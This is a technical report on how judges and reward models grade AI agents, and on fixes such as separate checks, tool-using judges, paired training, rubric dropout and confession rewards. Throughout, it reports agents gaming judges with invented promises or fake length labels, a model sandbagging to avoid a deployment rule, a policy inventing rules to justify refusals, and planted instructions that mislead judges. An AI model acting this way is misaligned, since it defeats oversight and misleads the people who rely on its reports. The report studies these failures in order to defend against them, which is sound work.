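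Davies and Bearman want developers to publish five indicators so that outsiders can follow this trend. The indicators include outside access to the raw reasoning and *uplift*, how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the actions alone. Between them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have disclosed all five, but no single company has. Uplift is the most useful indicator for deciding what a grader should see. While it is large, a developer has a strong reason not to let the reward depend on the reasoning. If it falls towards zero, evaluators will have to rely on the tool calls, their results and the final state of the environment, whether or not the reasoning was ever graded.

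## How can a grader be made to check what it is shown?

A judge that receives the right material may still not use it. Mohammadi's step-checking judge received every tool result but accepted most of the invented promises. Warning judges not to trust the agent's account helped some of them but also made them reject more good runs, and majority votes hardly helped. Researchers have tried larger changes to how a grader works, how developers train it and how its scores become rewards.

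### Separate checks, and how to combine them

Mohammadi's judge had to find every kind of fault in one pass. Its instructions were to check each step against the procedure in order, so it may have paid more attention to the tool calls than to the sentences in the reply. A developer could instead ask the judge separately whether the agent followed the procedure, whether a tool result supports each claim in the reply, and whether the reply answers the request. Checking claims one at a time has helped GPT-6 Astra find many more of the false claims in coding agents' reports.

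Rosset and colleagues split the work of their web-agent grader into separate steps. One model call writes the rubric from the task alone, because a model that writes and applies a rubric in the same call tends to choose criteria that suit what the agent did. The grader then scores the rubric with and without the screenshots, so that an unsupported claim shows up as a difference between the two scores. Another pass looks for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in the cart, since no rubric written in advance can list them all. The grader outputs a process score for how well the agent worked and a separate yes-or-no verdict on whether the user got what they wanted.

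The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned:

$$r_{\text{proc}} = \frac{\sum_i \text{earned points}_i}{\sum_i \text{maximum points}_i}$$

When people scored the same runs, the study counted a score of 0.8 or more as a success. With a pass mark like this, averaging can hide a failed check. Suppose a refund rubric gives one point each for verifying the customer, finding the order, reading the policy, confirming eligibility, paying the right amount and replying. A run that skips only the eligibility check scores 5/6, or 0.83, and passes. The separate verdict might not reflect the fault either, because the customer got the right refund. A longer rubric makes the problem worse, since a run could fail any four of 20 equal criteria and still pass.

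An alternative is to make some checks mandatory, so that failing any of them fails the run, and to average only the rest. But each mandatory check adds a chance of failing a good run. If six mandatory checks each independently fail 3% of good runs, about 17% of good runs will fail at least one. So it makes sense to reserve mandatory checks for serious violations and to have a program do them where possible.

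The agent benchmark *Gaia2* (2026) uses a strict rule of this kind. Its verifier compares the agent's actions with a reference list and passes a run only if the run contains every listed action that changes the environment. A program compares fixed fields such as ID numbers, and a language model judges only free text. On 450 labelled transcripts, the verifier agreed with the labels 98% of the time. But it doesn't check whether the agent looked anything up. If an eligibility check is only a lookup, this verifier would pass the faulty refund too, because even a strict rule can't catch a skipped step that it doesn't cover.

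### Judges that gather evidence

An agent judge can call tools before it gives a verdict. You et al. describe this process as a loop. The judge starts with the material it was given. At each step it chooses an action, such as opening a file, and uses the result to update its information. The number of steps can be fixed in advance or depend on what the judge finds, and the judge bases its verdict on all the information it has when it stops.

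*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models as judges with and without tools on 516 transcripts of web research, file and database work, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's actions so that the judge could inspect the final state. Tools raised GPT-5 mini's average F1 score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. Four other models, tested on three kinds of task each, improved in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score on file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, so a stronger model can also make up for the lack of them.

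These F1 scores look better than they are. The published error rates imply that about 45% of the file transcripts were successes, so a judge that accepted every one of them would score 62. The error rates themselves are more informative. These are DeepSeek-V3.2's:

| Task | Failures accepted, no tools | Failures accepted, with tools | Successes rejected, no tools | Successes rejected, with tools |
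|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 44% | 41% | 30% | 17% |
| Deep web search | 21% | 36% | 49% | 17% |
| Files | 50% | 49% | 30% | 9% |
| Databases | 70% | 57% | 11% | 6% |
| PowerPoint | 11% | 11% | 54% | 21% |
| Word | 39% | 28% | 25% | 17% |
| Excel | 33% | 19% | 28% | 21% |

Tools mostly helped DeepSeek recognise successful runs. With tools, it still accepted about half of the failed runs on file tasks, and it accepted more wrong results on deep web searches than it did without them.

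The judge made most of its remaining errors despite having the evidence it needed. On file tasks, Shi and colleagues attribute about 56% of them to misread tool results and 37% to faulty reasoning from the right evidence. In one task, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder, but it left one copy of each where it was. The judge found all seven pairs of duplicates and considered the strict reading of the instruction, but accepted the agent's reading as "defensible".

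An agent judge could also be misled by the final state in the refund case. If it queried the database, it would find an eligible customer and a correct payment, which is good evidence about the outcome. But only the transcript or a log shows whether the agent being graded checked eligibility before paying.

When all the evidence is already in the text, agent judges have no consistent advantage over reward models that reason without tools. You et al. compared five agent judges with three such reward models. On RM-Bench, a set of response pairs, one agent judge scored 83.7 and the other four scored between 50 and 67, while the reward models scored 70 to 74. On JudgeBench, the best agent judge scored just below two of the reward models. The systems use different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tools.

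The survey also warns that each tool call adds cost and delay, and that an early mistake can cause errors in later checks. The judge may retrieve text containing instructions aimed at it, and its actions may have side effects. Giving the judge a copy of the environment, as the replays in *AJ-Bench* do, protects the real records, but instructions that the agent has left in a file can still mislead the judge.

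### Training on matched pairs

Developers can train a reward model to ignore differences that don't matter. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) shows why this is needed. In the maths portion of the benchmark RewardBench, every correct solution has its answer in a box and every wrong one has it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

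Their remedy adds a penalty to the training objective. If $s$ is the human score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\tilde y$ is a paraphrase of $y$, the reward model $R$ minimises the average of

$$\big(R(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

The first term keeps the scores close to the human ones, and the second penalises any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. $\alpha$ was usually 10. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench before and after many kinds of edits that should not change which response is better.

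| Category | Ordinary training, original | Ordinary training, edited | With penalty, original | With penalty, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Wu and colleagues report that the penalty roughly halves the drop in accuracy that edits cause on hard chat. But more than half of that improvement comes from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original responses, while accuracy on the edited ones rises by 3.6 points. On safety, the model trained with the penalty is less accurate on both the original and the edited responses. The lower accuracy on original responses may not be a real loss if the ordinary model was relying partly on accidental cues such as the answer format.

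The benefit also extends to edits the model never saw in training. In one such edit, the researchers put the better response into the prompt and told the model to ignore it. The ordinary model's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 28.2%, while the new model's fell from 82.6% to 65.8%. The new model was also more useful for choosing and training on responses. AI judges preferred the results obtained with it in up to 59% of comparisons with the ordinary model.

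A model trained only to ignore differences could also start ignoring ones that matter. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, therefore train on both kinds of pair, in a method called Crome. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. The researchers also attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them as ties, since neither answer is any use there. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

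$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

This term is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. The paper's combined formula has the wrong sign on this term, which would reward differences between the scores. The tied pairs should also discourage a reward model from ignoring the question when it scores answers.

With Gemma 2 9B as the base model, Crome raised the accuracy of a Bradley-Terry reward model on RewardBench from 79.1% to 85.5%. An earlier method of adding training pairs reached 83.5% overall but scored higher than Crome on hard chat, 69.2% to 65.8%. In a version that compares two responses directly, Crome scored higher than the earlier method on 21 of 23 kinds of edit. But its accuracy fell by 19.8% after the edits, compared with 21.5% for the earlier method, so much of its lead comes from being more accurate before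 the edits. Every version that included tied pairs beat one trained only on better and worse rewrites.

These two methods are easier to adapt to agents than interaction distillation because they change the comparisons a reward model learns from rather than its attention, although both studies used single replies. Fault injection already produces suitable pairs. Removing the eligibility check from a copy of a refund run creates a pair that differs in something that matters, while rewording the thoughts in a copy creates a pair that should tie.

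### Varying the rubric during training

Developers can also change how they train the policy while keeping the same judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini scoring each response against a rubric. Every 20 steps, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, grade the policy's responses to questions from a separate benchmark.

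Both judges' scores rose at first. On the medical questions, Claude's score for the largest policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. Claude isn't always right, but a constant bias wouldn't explain why its score fell while the other judge's rose. The responses also turned into templates of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

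Rubric dropout removes a random selection of criteria from the reward at each step. If $s_k$ is 1 when a response meets criterion $k$, $w_k$ is the criterion's weight and $m_k$ is 1 when the criterion is kept, the reward is

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

All responses to the same prompt in a step are graded on the same criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. A template that satisfies "well organised" now raises the reward only when that criterion is kept. The table gives Claude's scores for the largest policy, which has 8 billion parameters.

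| Criteria dropped | Medical, best | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slows the decline after the peak. A developer who can regularly run the stronger judge might do about as well by stopping training at the peak. Dropout is more useful without such a judge, because it needs no extra grading. Dropping 60% of the criteria made the medical results slightly worse than dropping none. Each setting had only one training run, so the small medical differences could be due to chance.

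Rubrics often state the same requirement twice. With 50% dropout, both copies disappear together only a quarter of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a block raises this to half, and it improved Claude's scores further.

The method could work badly for mandatory steps. If two refund attempts differ only in whether the agent confirmed eligibility, 50% dropout gives them the same reward half the time. Yang and colleagues found that dropout adds the most noise when a response's advantage depends on a single criterion. That helps when the criterion rewards a shortcut, but it could also weaken the reward for a necessary step like the eligibility check. They didn't test exempting such criteria from dropout, though it would be a simple change. Dropout also doesn't improve the judge itself, so a fault the judge never detects still won't lower the policy's reward.

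### A separate reward for admitting faults

A missing disclosure is hard for a judge to notice because it leaves no text to check. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to elicit a disclosure. After the model answers, a message asks it for a "confession" that lists the instructions it should have followed, says whether it followed each one and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a fault.

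OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and didn't confess was 4.4%. This seems to be a share of all responses, not only those that broke an instruction. If the model had broken an instruction in a quarter of its responses, it would have failed to confess in about 18% of those cases.

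The judge that grades confessions can be fooled too, so it isn't obvious why a model would confess honestly. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that an honest confession is usually easier to get rewarded than a dishonest one. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding task and a 50% chance of fooling the tests. Cheating earns more reward on the task. But if the judge believes a false denial 50% of the time and an honest admission more often, the model then earns more reward for its confession by admitting that it cheated. An admission should be easier to verify because the judge knows where to look.

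In one experiment, OpenAI used the same weak judge to reward both the model's answers and its confessions. The model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was poor at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge became worse at detecting these failures. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures. This case is favourable because even a poor judge can check a sentence's length once the model has identified the sentence.

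Confessions are less reliable when the model doesn't know that it made a mistake. They also cover only the questions in the request. After a later training run, confessions seemed to get worse on a test that gives models a reason to do badly on purpose. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't admit that it did so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models. In an early comparison, monitors often did worse with confessions than with the model's reasoning. Barak and colleagues note that many of those tests measured whether hints or biases influenced the model, not whether it did something wrong.

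A confession doesn't stop the model from cheating, and the model keeps the reward for an answer that fooled the judge. If the refund agent confesses that it skipped the eligibility check, it can still send the customer the same reply. The developer can use the confession to find and fix the gap in the main grader, but lowering that run's reward because of the confession would again give the model a reason to hide the fault.

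### Testing a fix

A fix can look successful only because the grader has become stricter. Rosset and colleagues compared graders with human labels on 140 web-agent runs. The graders included versions of two older ones that used a newer model. Cohen's kappa measures how much a grader agrees with the labels beyond what chance would produce.

| Grader | Model | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Cohen's kappa |
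|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 |
| Rosset and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 |

With the newer model, WebJudge accepted far fewer failures, but it rejected more than half of the successes and agreed with people less than before. The drop in accepted failures alone would have looked like an improvement.

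A test of a fix should therefore start by running the old and new graders several times each on the same faulty transcripts and the clean originals they were made from. The results should include each grader's flag rates on faulty and clean transcripts and the difference between them. If the graders output scores, the researcher can set their pass marks so that both reject the same share of good transcripts, then compare how many faults each misses.

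There should be many good transcripts, including unusual but valid runs. Mohammadi's 100 clean runs were too few to show that false alarms are rare. About 370 clean runs without a false alarm would be needed to bring the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate below 1%.

The test also needs faults that were not used to design or train the fix. If a developer trains a judge on the support desk's four invented promises, the test should use different promises and mistakes that agents made on their own. It should also include harmless edits, such as reworded thoughts or an unnecessary but permitted lookup, to check whether the judge has merely learned to flag anything that looks altered.

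If the grader will provide rewards, the researcher should also train a small policy against it. Measuring exposure beforehand can suggest which loophole the policy will find first. During training, a stronger judge whose grades don't affect the reward can grade samples at regular intervals, as in the dropout experiments. People should read some of those samples too, because Liu and colleagues' policy fooled even the stronger judge by inventing rules to justify its refusals.
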